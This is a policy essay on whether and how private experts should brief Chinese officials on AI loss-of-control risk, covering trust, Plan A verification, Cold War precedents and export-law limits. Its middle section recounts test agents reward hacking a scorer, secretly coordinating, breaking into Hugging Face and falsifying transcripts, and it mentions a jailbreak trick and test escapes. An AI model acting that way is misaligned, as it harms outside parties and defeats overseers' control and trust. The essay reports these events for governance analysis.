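Some Zhihu users saw *AI 2027* as an attempt to influence American policy. Others in the thread placed the forecast in an "AGI Manhattan Consensus" around OpenAI and criticized its treatment of semiconductor controls, according to *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*. A reader who responded to that study in English said the repeated theft of model weights would make Chinese readers dismiss the scenario as more "China bad" noise, and thought it would have worked better if Chinese companies in the story had competed with good models of their own.

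An official could make a better case for suspicion than these members of the public did. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in funding to keep up. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War." In March he, Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt published *Superintelligence Strategy*, the best-known plan for keeping the peace. Schmidt had chaired a government commission that called for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Anyone in Beijing who looked up Wang and Schmidt would find this within minutes.

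Americans also doubt the motives behind Chinese statements. When Chinese officials and state media say that chip controls don't work, Anthropic supposes that they are "likely angling to influence US policymakers". Anthropic may be right, but it shouldn't be surprised if Chinese officials are just as suspicious of what it says about safety.

A briefing would do more harm if an official believed only part of it than if he believed none of it. The power of American AI is easier to check than its danger, so an official who believes only what he can confirm will accept the power and doubt the danger, which gives him a reason to race. Complete disbelief would do little harm beyond a wasted meeting and making officials less receptive to the next briefer.

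Suspicion of Americans hasn't stopped Chinese institutions from reaching similar conclusions about AI risk. TC260 warned of both self-improving AI and foreign export controls, and the foreign ministry called for safeguards a day after accusing Amodei of fearmongering. Chinese officials can apparently take a concern seriously even when they reject the person raising it, but they are more likely to do so when they already partly share it.

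### Would other people pay for it?

If a briefer misjudges the meeting, Chinese researchers who hold the same views have to live with the consequences after the briefer flies home. If the leadership decided that advanced AI was a matter of national survival, it might classify the subject, as it did with nuclear weapons, and cut researchers off from foreign colleagues. It might also become suspicious of those who had been repeating what Americans say.

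The evidence for this risk is indirect. The Human Rights Foundation in New York said in a statement that July (HRF 2026) that critics of AI surveillance in China had faced censorship and reprisals, and that the state had silenced journalists, labor advocates and lawyers who challenged harm from AI. The foundation did not name any AI safety researchers. People who criticize the police are also in a very different position from people who warn about a danger that Xi himself has mentioned. Zeng Yi and Xue Lan told an audience at an American senator's event that AI threatens human existence, and Xue's institute publicized the event. The reported confiscation of passports from some DeepSeek staff shows that the authorities do restrict AI researchers, but those staff build advanced models, and the confiscation may have had nothing to do with their opinions on safety.

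One incident shows how a foreign document can hurt Chinese safety advocates even when no one accuses them of anything. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in July 2025 when the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan. The plan opens by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at one meeting said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for guardrails. The remark is secondhand and comes from one person, but it is plausible, because opponents of guardrails could now say that China would be restraining itself while its rival sped up.

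Accusations of serving a foreign power are easier to document in Washington. After Bernie Sanders shared his panel with Zeng and Xue, conservatives criticized him for "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Doug Kelly, who runs a policy advocacy group funded by Meta, said that Chinese propaganda was meant to persuade Americans to stop building data centers, and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it". Since even a senator in an open political system can face such accusations, a professor in Beijing has reason to be careful.

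The party-state's drafters discuss loss of control in public, so raising the subject in a briefing would not be dangerous in itself. The risk is greater for anyone who arranges the meeting, translates at it or is named there as a supporter. Those people can judge the danger better than a visitor, and they should be able to refuse to take part or be named.

### Is it right to work with the party-state?

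HRF asks for "clear-eyed caution" in cooperating with China on AI, but does not tell governments to refuse all cooperation. It warns against mistaking the lack of visible opposition to AI in China for public agreement. A Chinese official who welcomes limits on AI is speaking for the party-state, and the citizens those limits affect may have had no say.

A briefing could also make repression easier to justify. Chinese rules already require AI to uphold "core socialist values", and the word *anquan* covers both technical safety and state security. A ministry that hears that AI must stay under control may further restrict what AI systems can say and who can use them, and describe those restrictions as safety measures. Advocates of briefing usually reply that a misaligned superintelligence would kill dissidents along with everyone else, and that Washington negotiated nuclear limits with the Soviet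 Union without endorsing its labor camps. These arguments justify talking about extinction, but they are a weaker defense of helping Beijing design general systems for monitoring AI, which officials could use for other purposes.

Anthropic's objection, in its May 2026 paper on AI leadership, is more about power than complicity. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and the company fears that advanced AI could replace them. It therefore wants the United States to stay well ahead in AI. It also supports safety talks with Chinese experts "when possible", and believes they will go best while the American lead is large. By that reasoning, a briefing is acceptable if it informs Chinese experts about shared risks without helping China catch up.

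The company supports this with evidence that Chinese developers take less care. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures concern misuse by users more than loss of control. They could also be a reason for more contact, since Chinese companies with weak safety practices have the most to learn.

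Anthropic claims that talks go best when one side negotiates from far ahead, but it gives no historical example. A country that is behind might accept limits on everyone, or it might stall until it has caught up. Anthropic also expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028, the same year it hopes to see a lead of 12 to 24 months. Waiting for that lead could therefore delay serious talks until after the most dangerous systems exist.

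Other critics think the harm comes from talk of a race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who is writing a paper on the subject with several colleagues, calls the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. An article in Transformer that draws on the paper traces how American companies have used the idea. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that regulation could leave the United States behind China. In 2024 opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests said it would let China take the lead. Meanwhile, China's main economic planning agency compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which a country can benefit from by using them widely, without having to invent them first.

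These critics are probably right that many Americans exaggerate how hard Beijing is pursuing AGI, but that doesn't mean there is no contest. Companies can profit from a story that is partly true, and China's minister of state security has called AI a new arena of great-power rivalry. Still, the critics' argument affects which briefings are risky. If Beijing still thinks of AI mainly as something like electricity, an American who describes it as a race for world domination would introduce the very idea a briefing should most avoid spreading. Describing a documented failure of control would spread that idea much less, though Chinese officials could still read it in the opening line of Washington's own plan.

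## Weigh the risks of not briefing

Not briefing Chinese policymakers avoids the risks of briefing them but carries others. Chinese developers might build a dangerous system without knowing what had already gone wrong elsewhere. Officials might mistake an accident, or a sudden advance in American AI, for an attack. Both governments might come to want an agreement but have no draft ready. If Beijing discovered that Americans had hidden a danger from it, it would have less reason to believe the next warning.

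An incident in July 2026 makes several of these costs easier to judge.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

That month OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It ran them on a benchmark called ExploitGym, with their usual refusals weakened, in an environment without direct internet access. It started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone.

Flaws in the benchmark made some of the agents' tasks impossible. These agents looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave each other messages through shared software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the software as a message board and posted over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets.

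OpenAI (2026) first said that the agents broke in to get the test's solutions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August that they were mainly trying to understand the automated scorer so that they could fool it. Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone, and they joined in even though they recognized that the attack was outside their task. Alan Woodward, an academic, told Scientific American that this was not "really running amok". He has a point, since the agents were still trying to pass OpenAI's test, but the company had lost control of how they did it.

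Hugging Face blamed a security incident on an autonomous system of agents and informed the police, but could not identify the model running the system (*Security incident disclosure*, July 16, 2026). Its engineers had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyze, but the safeguards on commercial models blocked their requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The engineers instead ran GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, on the company's own machines. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, took this as evidence of how much the US and Chinese AI industries rely on each other.

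On the day of the disclosure, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of its own role on July 20, nine days after the attack began, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already canceled them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI publicly identified its own models as the attacker the next day.

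### What other developers could learn from it

Any company that tests AI agents could learn from this incident. Impossible tasks can push agents to cheat, and agents meant to work alone can find each other. Developers can also miss warning signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several earlier cases of models breaking out of their test environments.

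Chinese companies will need these lessons soon. Experts quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) expected open models, especially Chinese ones, to be able to repeat the attack within months. Kokotajlo argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that much Chinese progress comes from copying American ideas. For example, everyone could see that Anthropic was investing heavily in coding agents and that it was working. But a company that copies a method from a finished product doesn't see what went wrong while others were developing it.

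Kokotajlo worries more about misalignment that a model hides. A company that fixed every fault it noticed could then grow more confident while the worst one remained.

Yet Chinese engineers can learn most of this without a private briefer, because METR's report and Kokotajlo's argument are online. The missing details are held by the American companies. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI, citing its intellectual property, allowed METR to publish 30 of them. An outside briefer doesn't have the rest either, so the companies are mostly responsible for this risk of not briefing.

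### If the victim had been a Chinese ministry

Suppose the agents had chosen to look for the information on a server at China's industry ministry. The ministry's security staff would have seen an intruder steal passwords and move from system to system over a weekend, with no sign of who was behind it. OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out what had happened because their engineers talked to each other. A Chinese ministry would be unlikely to call OpenAI, or to send it the logs if OpenAI called first.

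The ministry might trace the attack to OpenAI, an American company that had been testing its models' hacking skills with safeguards deliberately weakened. Washington now in effect approves frontier models before release, so Chinese officials could assume that the US government knew about the tests. China's minister of state security has already called such models a danger to critical infrastructure. OpenAI would then explain that the attack happened because its model was trying to cheat on a test.

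An official's reaction to that explanation would depend on what he believed beforehand. Suppose he starts out thinking that an attack like this has a 1 percent chance of being an accident, and that the evidence, such as the odd choice of target, is five times as likely after an accident as after a deliberate operation. He should then put the chance of an accident at about 5 percent. If he had known that AI agents sometimes break out of tests, and had started at 20 percent, the same evidence would raise his estimate to about 56 percent. The numbers are invented, but a briefing months earlier could matter more than any explanation afterward because it could raise his starting estimate.

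A briefing would also teach him what a good cover story sounds like. If American spies could fake the evidence, it would prove nothing, and he should stay at 20 percent. To move him further, OpenAI would have to show him records that spies could not easily fake. He could still challenge OpenAI's real records, because some of the agents had worked out how to falsify their own transcripts. METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. Its investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

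A misreading like this probably wouldn't start a war. Governments often hack each other and rarely respond with force. China would more likely accuse Washington, retaliate online and call off any talks on AI safety. The danger would be greater if the agents had shut down a power grid, or if the attack had come during a crisis over Taiwan. There will also be more chances for a mistake, since PBS reports that Anthropic's models have gained unauthorized access to three other organizations.

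Officials could misread a sudden advance in the same way. OpenAI disclosed in its statement that one of the attacking models was more capable than anything it had released. The company later said the model was a research prototype that it had never intended to release and had deactivated. An official in Beijing could reasonably wonder whether he had just learned of a secret weapon. He would be less alarmed if he already knew that American companies often have unreleased models stronger than their public ones, though he might also start asking what else they have.

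If a Chinese company's agents broke into the Pentagon, American officials would also have to decide whether to believe a strange excuse from a rival.

### When silence becomes concealment

Not briefing Beijing becomes concealment when a company or government knows about a specific danger to China and hides it, but not when a private expert simply never makes contact.

An honest account can look like concealment when it comes out in pieces, as OpenAI's did. On July 21 OpenAI described one break-in. A week later it added that its agents had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other services during the same incident. In late August it published the warning signs it had missed, and METR corrected OpenAI's explanation of the motive. OpenAI was probably reporting facts as it found them. According to The Decoder, METR says a full investigation of such an incident could take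 weeks or months. But a suspicious reader, such as a Chinese ministry waiting for the whole story, might well conclude that OpenAI was admitting only what it could no longer deny.

Deliberate concealment would be worse, and it might not last. If Chinese intelligence has penetrated American AI companies, as the companies' own security staff believe, it could find the internal record of an accident that Washington had denied. Beijing would then trust later warnings less, including those from private experts who had no part in the denial, and Chinese researchers who had vouched for the Americans could lose influence. No AI case shows how large this damage would be. The risk gives companies and governments a strong reason to report accidents that affect China, but it gives a private person little reason to brief anyone.

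### Plan A, and what Beijing would have to understand

The best-developed proposal for an agreement is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The team describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Companies would otherwise have built it in 2030.

Both countries would forbid the rapid automation of AI research. Companies would publish how they train their models and what they do in their research data centers, while customers' use of AI would stay private. Companies in other countries could use the published methods to catch up. Each government would regulate its own companies, and everyone could check the results.

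The proposal also covers what to do if the deal fails. Computing power would keep growing while the deal lasted, so a race that might have taken a year in 2029 could take a month in 2033. Each country would therefore need a way to destroy the other's new data centers. One option is to use chips that stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the rival country. Another is for the United States to build its new data centers in a country like Mongolia and for China to build its own in a country like Canada, so that each could seize the other's data centers without attacking its home territory.

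The United States would give up its lead in methods but keep its lead in computing power. The authors estimate a 5 to 20 percent chance of something like this happening. Even if it did, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe.

Chinese officials would need some reason to think the deal was better than competing before they signed it. They might come to believe that a company can lose control of its own AI, in which case limits on Chinese research would protect China too. Or they might conclude that they would not catch up, and that even six months in which only the United States had superintelligence would be dangerous. Kokotajlo says either belief could be enough, but he thinks Chinese leaders now hold neither and expect to win in the long run.

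The second belief could also set off a crash program, so it is safer to leave that argument to a government that can offer to slow down at the same time.

Chinese officials would also need to know where their own chips are. If smugglers had scattered American chips around China and the government had lost track of them, it could not prove that it was keeping to the deal, even if it was.

### How long verification would take

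In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo said it would be relatively easy to track where chips are and whether they are switched on. He said it would probably take more research to tell whether a chip is training a new model or serving customers, and still more to do so without exposing state secrets. He gave no dates. He said that if two countries had to enforce a deal at that point, they would have to shut down each other's data centers and send inspectors to check that the chips were cold.

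The verification tools would be cheap compared with the data centers. Kokotajlo's team estimates that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that verification would add between 0.1 and 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. Time is the bigger problem, because his median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, while the scenario's deal comes around 2029. The tools may therefore have to be ready before his plan would use them.

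American engineers can start on much of this without talking to anyone in Beijing. But China would have to install the devices in its own data centers, and Chinese officials are very unlikely to accept an American design that their engineers had not taken apart. If those engineers first see it once both leaders want a deal, the inspection alone could take months when there is too little time left. A lack of contact between technical experts is probably more harmful here than a failure to brief politicians.

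### What the war games show

Kokotajlo's team has run about 100 war games. In each, about ten people play the American president, the CCP, the heads of AI companies, the public and the AI systems. Each game covers roughly a year in six or seven turns.

In the earlier interview, Kokotajlo said there was strong demand for a deal in "probably a majority" of the games. The players did not trust each other, because either side could sign and then keep improving its AI in a hidden data center. By July 2026 he also described a minority of games in which the two countries agreed to shut down their data centers, often after an AI had escaped and usually too late. The team started about ten games with both governments already wanting something like Plan A. Those went much better on average, though a couple still ended very badly.

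We can't infer from these results how likely Beijing is to want a deal. The team chose the starting point, usually a race months away from automating AI research. It also used some of the games to write *AI 2027*, so those games are hardly independent support for it. The person playing the AI decides whether it is misaligned, and the person playing the CCP is guessing what the party would do.

But games can show what might block a plan. Players who wanted a deal kept failing because they couldn't check on each other, and real governments would have the same difficulty whatever they thought of AI. This supports work on verification. The games are much less informative about briefing, because the ones that went best assumed players were already interested in a deal, and a briefing is supposed to create that interest.

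### The critics of Plan A

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators see no problem with it, American regulators want to ban it, and the US president and Xi threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban on both sides. The critic doubts that any government would give a rival the power to wreck its economy without better rules.

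In a later comment, the critic compares this with nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect missiles in the air, but judging whether an AI project was about to run out of control would depend on experts who disagree with each other. Each government would therefore suspect that the other might use the switch for another purpose. For example, China might trigger it simply because the American economy depended more on AI.

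The critic also doubts that China would feel any need for the deal, since the American lead in AI is perhaps eight months and China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else. And the plan would let governments monitor nearly all use of AI, which the critic considers a serious threat to privacy.

Kokotajlo replied that even a loose arrangement would be better than none, and that he would welcome a better procedure. He conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it were catching up, but added that the United States would then have more reason to.

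A reader who replied to the team's announcement had the opposite worry about openness, that if researchers publish everything, someone might discover a method that produces superintelligence on modest hardware, and everyone would have it. Someone on the team's side replied that restricting what researchers say would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

Kokotajlo largely accepts a criticism from the writer Richard Ngo, who thinks domestic concerns may drive AI policy more than rivalry does. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he may regret writing a scenario in which nothing important happens until there is a deal with China. If American regulation should come first, the first step requires nothing from Beijing, and not briefing does less harm in the meantime. But the missing dispute procedure is a reason to brief, because Americans can't write rules that Beijing would accept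 without finding out what Beijing wants.

### Did explaining work on Moscow?

A briefing can prepare for an agreement only if an explanation can change a rival government's policy. American officials tried to persuade rivals this way at least twice during the Cold War.

In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union was building missile defenses around Moscow. Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense, thought neither country should have them, because if one side could shoot down some missiles, the other would build more, and both would end up poorer and no safer. In June 1967 he made this case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. McNamara later recalled that Kosygin went red in the face and answered that defense was moral and offense was immoral. Three months later McNamara announced that the United States would build a limited missile defense, officially to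 protect against China.

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two sites with 100 interceptors at each. By then Moscow had accepted the limits McNamara wanted, and his explanation may have slowly contributed to that.

We can't be confident that McNamara brought the Soviets to the talks, because other changes could have been enough without him. In June 1968 the US Senate voted to keep funding the American missile defense system, and three days later the Soviet foreign minister said that Moscow was ready to discuss limits. The Soviets now had an American program to stop. Their own system had run into technical trouble, and they were catching up in long-range missiles, so an agreement no longer meant accepting inferiority.

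American scientists had also been making the same case to Soviet colleagues for years. Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented it in 1964 at a Pugwash conference, where scientists from both sides discussed nuclear weapons. When formal talks opened in 1969, the Soviet delegation was interested in limiting missile defenses. The years of explaining probably helped Moscow see why a treaty should restrict defenses as well as offensive missiles. But they don't seem to have determined when Moscow was willing to negotiate, and the one conversation at Glassboro probably did little. Even with all these pressures, the treaty took almost five years from the summit, longer than Kokotajlo expects AI to take to automate AI research.

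The other case required less of Moscow. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could fire them without a code. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described such safeguards at a public conference in Michigan. American officials kept the design secret but publicized the idea, hoping the Soviets would protect their own weapons in the same way.

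The Soviet Union later installed blocking devices too, but it is hard to say how much the Americans contributed. Soviet leaders had always controlled their military tightly. In the early years they relied largely on storing warheads apart from missiles, and they needed blocking devices more once they kept armed missiles ready to launch. The American speech saved them some time at most, since they might have reached the same solution without it.

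It was still sensible, because a lock was useful to Moscow whatever Washington did next. Advice on testing AI agents safely is similar, since a Chinese company would benefit from it even if no American company slowed down. Asking China to hold back its AI research is much closer to what McNamara asked of Kosygin.

### Do Chinese experts need a foreign warning?

Gao Wen, Xue Lan and TC260 have all written about catastrophic AI risk already, and even the leadership has publicly expressed more worry than Kokotajlo suggests.

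But these experts can't tell their own government what Washington would do. A Chinese scientist may understand how an agent escapes but not know whether American officials would admit that one had broken into a ministry, what evidence they would hand over, or which inspections an American president would accept. Only people who know the American side can help with that, and most private briefers know little more about it than the scientist does.

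The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design his country's hydrogen bomb, was in a similar position. In July 1967, a month after Glassboro, he wrote to the Soviet leadership urging it to accept the American proposal on missile defense, and asked for permission to publish an article on the subject. He understood missiles without American help, but he could not recommend accepting a proposal until Washington had made one. The leadership ignored his letter and refused to let him publish.

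## Decide what to say and what to withhold

A private briefer can choose which facts to bring and how much detail to give, but can't tell Chinese officials what Washington would accept. Choosing the facts is difficult because one document often contains both a warning and information that would help someone build a stronger AI. It is therefore better to decide what to share statement by statement than document by document.

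### Four classes of information

- Evidence of danger shows how AI systems have escaped their developers' control, or how they could. One example is that agents in a test attacked an outside company in order to cheat.
- Methods for reducing danger help developers prevent, notice or stop such behavior, for instance by checking whether agents that should work alone are leaving each other messages.
- Evidence of capability shows what a system can do or how far a developer has got, such as a test score or the existence of a stronger unreleased model.
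- Methods for gaining capability help someone build a stronger system. They include training recipes, unpublished research results and model weights.

A briefer can sort the material in five steps.

1. Split each document into single statements.
2. Ask what a good Chinese engineer could do with each statement the next morning. He might be able to build a stronger system, build a safer one, judge how far ahead an American company is, or only understand what can go wrong.
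3. If a statement fits two classes, remove detail until it fits only the safer one. If that proves impossible, treat it as belonging to the riskier one.
4. Check whether the statement is already public. Repeating it then gives away little, though the decision to bring it up may still tell the listener something.
5. Read everything that remains in one sitting, because several harmless facts can add up to a sensitive one.

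Evidence of danger and methods for reducing it are usually safe to share, because Americans are better off if Chinese developers keep control of their systems. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligence, so all have a reason to spread solutions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by scientists from several countries, compares this kind of sharing to cooperation between Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but work together on safety information and standards.

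There are exceptions. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a guide for unofficial talks between experts, warns that if a country reveals a weakness in the AI running its critical infrastructure, it also shows rivals where to attack.

A briefing should leave out methods for making AI more capable. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concedes that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of them eventually, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up. A briefer also doesn't need these methods, because an official can understand why an AI might deceive its developers without learning how to train a more capable one.

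### Why evidence of capability is disputed

An official who doubts that AI can hack won't worry about an AI hacking its way out of a test. A convincing warning therefore has to include some evidence of what AI can do, but he can also learn from that evidence how far American companies have got.

Guest and Williams describe how a warning can accidentally reveal what unreleased models can do. If an American expert dwells on AI-enabled cyberattacks, her listeners may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that she has seen new hacking abilities in an unreleased model. They may conclude the same if they hear that a company has suddenly tightened its safeguards.

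Some researchers want governments to reveal more. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that the United States and China tell each other where their major data centers are and what their internal AI can do. Each could then judge whether the other was close to building something catastrophic, and regularly sharing this information would prepare them for verification. This is reasonable for governments, which can demand something in return, but a private briefer would get nothing back and has no authority to disclose a company's internal progress.

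Mathematical models of technology races give a further reason to withhold information. Guest and Williams compare two. In the older one, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a race gets more dangerous as the competitors learn more about each other's capabilities. In the newer one, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, that happens only if a small lead makes a competitor much more likely to win. Anyone who believes *AI 2027* thinks a lead of a few months could decide the race, so under both models that person has reason to say little about capabilities. But the models assume that developers pursue their interests consistently, and real companies and ministries may not.

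The best compromise is to use published evidence about released models, and only as much as is necessary to support the warning. For a briefing on loss of control, it is enough to say that released models can find and exploit software flaws. Including success rates and guesses about next year's model would greatly add to the impression of a race while doing little to strengthen the warning.

### Which safety research rivals can share

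Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, propose criteria for joint research that also work for a briefing. They identify four risks, which a briefer can turn into questions:

- Could this advance the most capable AI anywhere in the world?
- Would it help the rival catch up or pull ahead?
- Would it expose other secrets, such as the weak points of a power grid?
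- Would it give the rival a chance to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor in shared software?

By these criteria, they consider verification and shared protocols easier to work on together than shared infrastructure and evaluations. Verification can be limited to confirming a claim one side has already made, such as how much computing power a training run used. A protocol, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly records what both sides know. But a shared computing cluster could be used to train dangerous systems as well as study them.

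Evaluations are risky to share because testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model. One of their tricks, telling the model to "think step by step", improved results on many tasks so much that some developers built it into their products. A tester who shares an unpublished trick like this is sharing a way to make models more capable.

Guest and Williams would still share some evaluations. They distinguish tests of offensive abilities, such as knowledge of bioweapons, from tests of evasive abilities, such as whether an AI can copy itself to a server its developer doesn't control. A rival would find it hard to turn evasive abilities into a weapon, since the AI would be escaping the rival too. They admit that methods for testing evasive abilities could also help people build better agents. Someone briefing policymakers on loss of control can avoid most of that problem by describing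 the results without the methods.

Both papers rely on reasoning rather than on a record of what leaked from past talks. Bucknall and colleagues also did not try to measure benefits, so what they rank as least risky to share may not be what would help most.

### Three hard cases

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's test results, misbehavior and safeguards. It may contain material from all four classes. Once it is public, a briefer can hand over the whole document, but should start with the pages on misbehavior, because an American who starts with the tables of scores is promoting the model. Briefers should not bring unpublished drafts.

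An incident report needs more cutting. In the Hugging Face case, a briefing can say that agents joined the attack, which is evidence of danger, and explain how to notice contact between agents sooner, which would reduce that danger. It can leave out how strong OpenAI's unreleased model is, because that is evidence of capability and the warning doesn't depend on it. It can also leave out a walk-through of how the agents broke in, which would mainly teach hacking.

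The hardest case is a safety technique that makes models more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give higher-rated answers. The model then follows instructions better, which makes it safer and a better product. RAND points out that developers could use the technique to train a model in party ideology as easily as in American values. Research into how models work internally has also inspired a few designs that are more efficient, which especially helps developers who are short of chips.

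Sheehan (2026) argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that if a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. This test is sensible in principle, but nobody can measure safety and capability that precisely or in the same units. An easier test is whether the technique has already been published. Training with human feedback has been in the open literature for years, so explaining it reveals nothing new, but an unpublished improvement to it should stay private until its developer decides to share it.

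Sharing even a technique that only improves safety can increase risk. American officials were willing to share nuclear locks with Moscow but not with Pakistan, because they feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons closer to launch if it trusted its control over them. A ministry that thought someone had solved AI safety might likewise put AI into weapons sooner. The briefer should therefore explain both what each method does and how it fails.

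### Give both governments the same problem

In *AI 2027*, China steals an American model and ends up with the weaker superintelligence. The insult in that story makes the warning harder for a Chinese official to take in, and he may remember mainly that China must not fall behind.

The warning doesn't depend on those roles. Suppose a company has an AI that does most of its research, and the staff find signs that the AI is hiding something. A foreign competitor is a few months behind. The company and its government must decide whether to stop, with incomplete evidence and no way of knowing whether the competitor would stop too. This scenario works whether the company is in Hangzhou or San Francisco. A briefer can test any scenario by swapping the countries. If it no longer makes sense, it probably depended on blaming one of them.

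Some Chinese scholars already prefer this approach. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University, includes loss of control among the risks both countries share. Sun Chenghao suggests that the two countries think of themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors. Xiao Qian warns that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile acts. This is good evidence of which language will be familiar, but weaker evidence of how a ministry would react to it.

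A briefer shouldn't pretend the rivalry doesn't exist. The official can read the original scenario online and would wonder why an American had removed half of it. The Hangzhou version keeps the rivalry as the reason both governments find it hard to stop.

A private researcher has no say over chip controls and should explain that at the start. Government talks on AI tend to stall over restrictions and sanctions, according to an article on China-US Focus, and Sheehan thinks Washington should refuse to trade looser controls for Chinese promises on safety. The researcher should also describe what systems did rather than what either government meant by building them, since, as ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* notes, neither side trusts the other to judge intent.

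The Oxford Martin School's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* is a useful starting point for wording. It looks for common ground in more than 40 American and Chinese documents and excludes topics the researchers considered too sensitive.

### Admit doubts and interests

A briefer should give a range of dates for AGI and name people who disagree with it. Kokotajlo and his colleagues differed by about three years, and other researchers doubt that today's methods will lead to AGI at all. An American who left out this disagreement would look ignorant or dishonest, because Chinese experts know about it. In the Tsinghua collection, Lu Chuanying describes the dispute between the AI scientists Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis over whether large models can lead to AGI.

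If the briefer admits doubt about when AGI will arrive, an official may take it as permission to wait. She can reduce that risk by separating her forecast from what has already happened, since agents have broken out of tests regardless of when AGI arrives. She can also say what would make her expect AGI sooner, such as several companies reporting that AI runs most of their research unaided.

Findings by Chinese researchers are harder to dismiss as an American trick, and an official can call the people who produced them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) relays a judgment that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk evaluations have become more like American and British ones and use some of the same methods. It also found that Chinese companies had not yet systematically adopted tests for dangerous capabilities, so there is still something to discuss. The briefer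 should cite only published work and not claim a living researcher as an ally without asking first.

She should also disclose who pays her, whether she owns shares in an AI company, what she thinks of chip controls and whom she will tell about the meeting. Disclosure won't remove an official's suspicion of her motives, but he would trust her less if he found these things out later.

### The legal limits

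An American researcher acting privately has to consider several laws, and should see a lawyer before the meeting.

US export controls bind private people, and telling a foreigner about a controlled technology can count as exporting it. The main exclusion is for published information. *§ 734.7 Published* (eCFR, the government's online but not official legal edition of its regulations, as of August 2026) excludes unclassified technology from the Export Administration Regulations once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on an open website or presenting it at a conference that the interested public can attend is enough. Some encryption software and certain files for making gun parts remain controlled even when public. *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023) similarly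 excludes results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish.

A researcher who describes an unpublished training method in a closed meeting may need an export license, because speaking there does not count as publication. Discussing only published papers carries little risk under the export rules. Someone who has worked at an AI company may also have signed a confidentiality agreement that covers much more than those rules do.

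The Logan Act, in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations* chapter, forbids US citizens anywhere to deal with a foreign government without authority in order to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States or to defeat American measures. Violators face up to three years in prison. The Federalist Society's *The Logan Act* calls the law "rarely-invoked", and the Congressional Research Service's *Conducting Foreign Relations Without Authority* reports that some people think it may be unconstitutional. Explaining how an AI agent escaped a test seems far from what the act forbids, but advising Beijing on how to get around chip controls is much closer.

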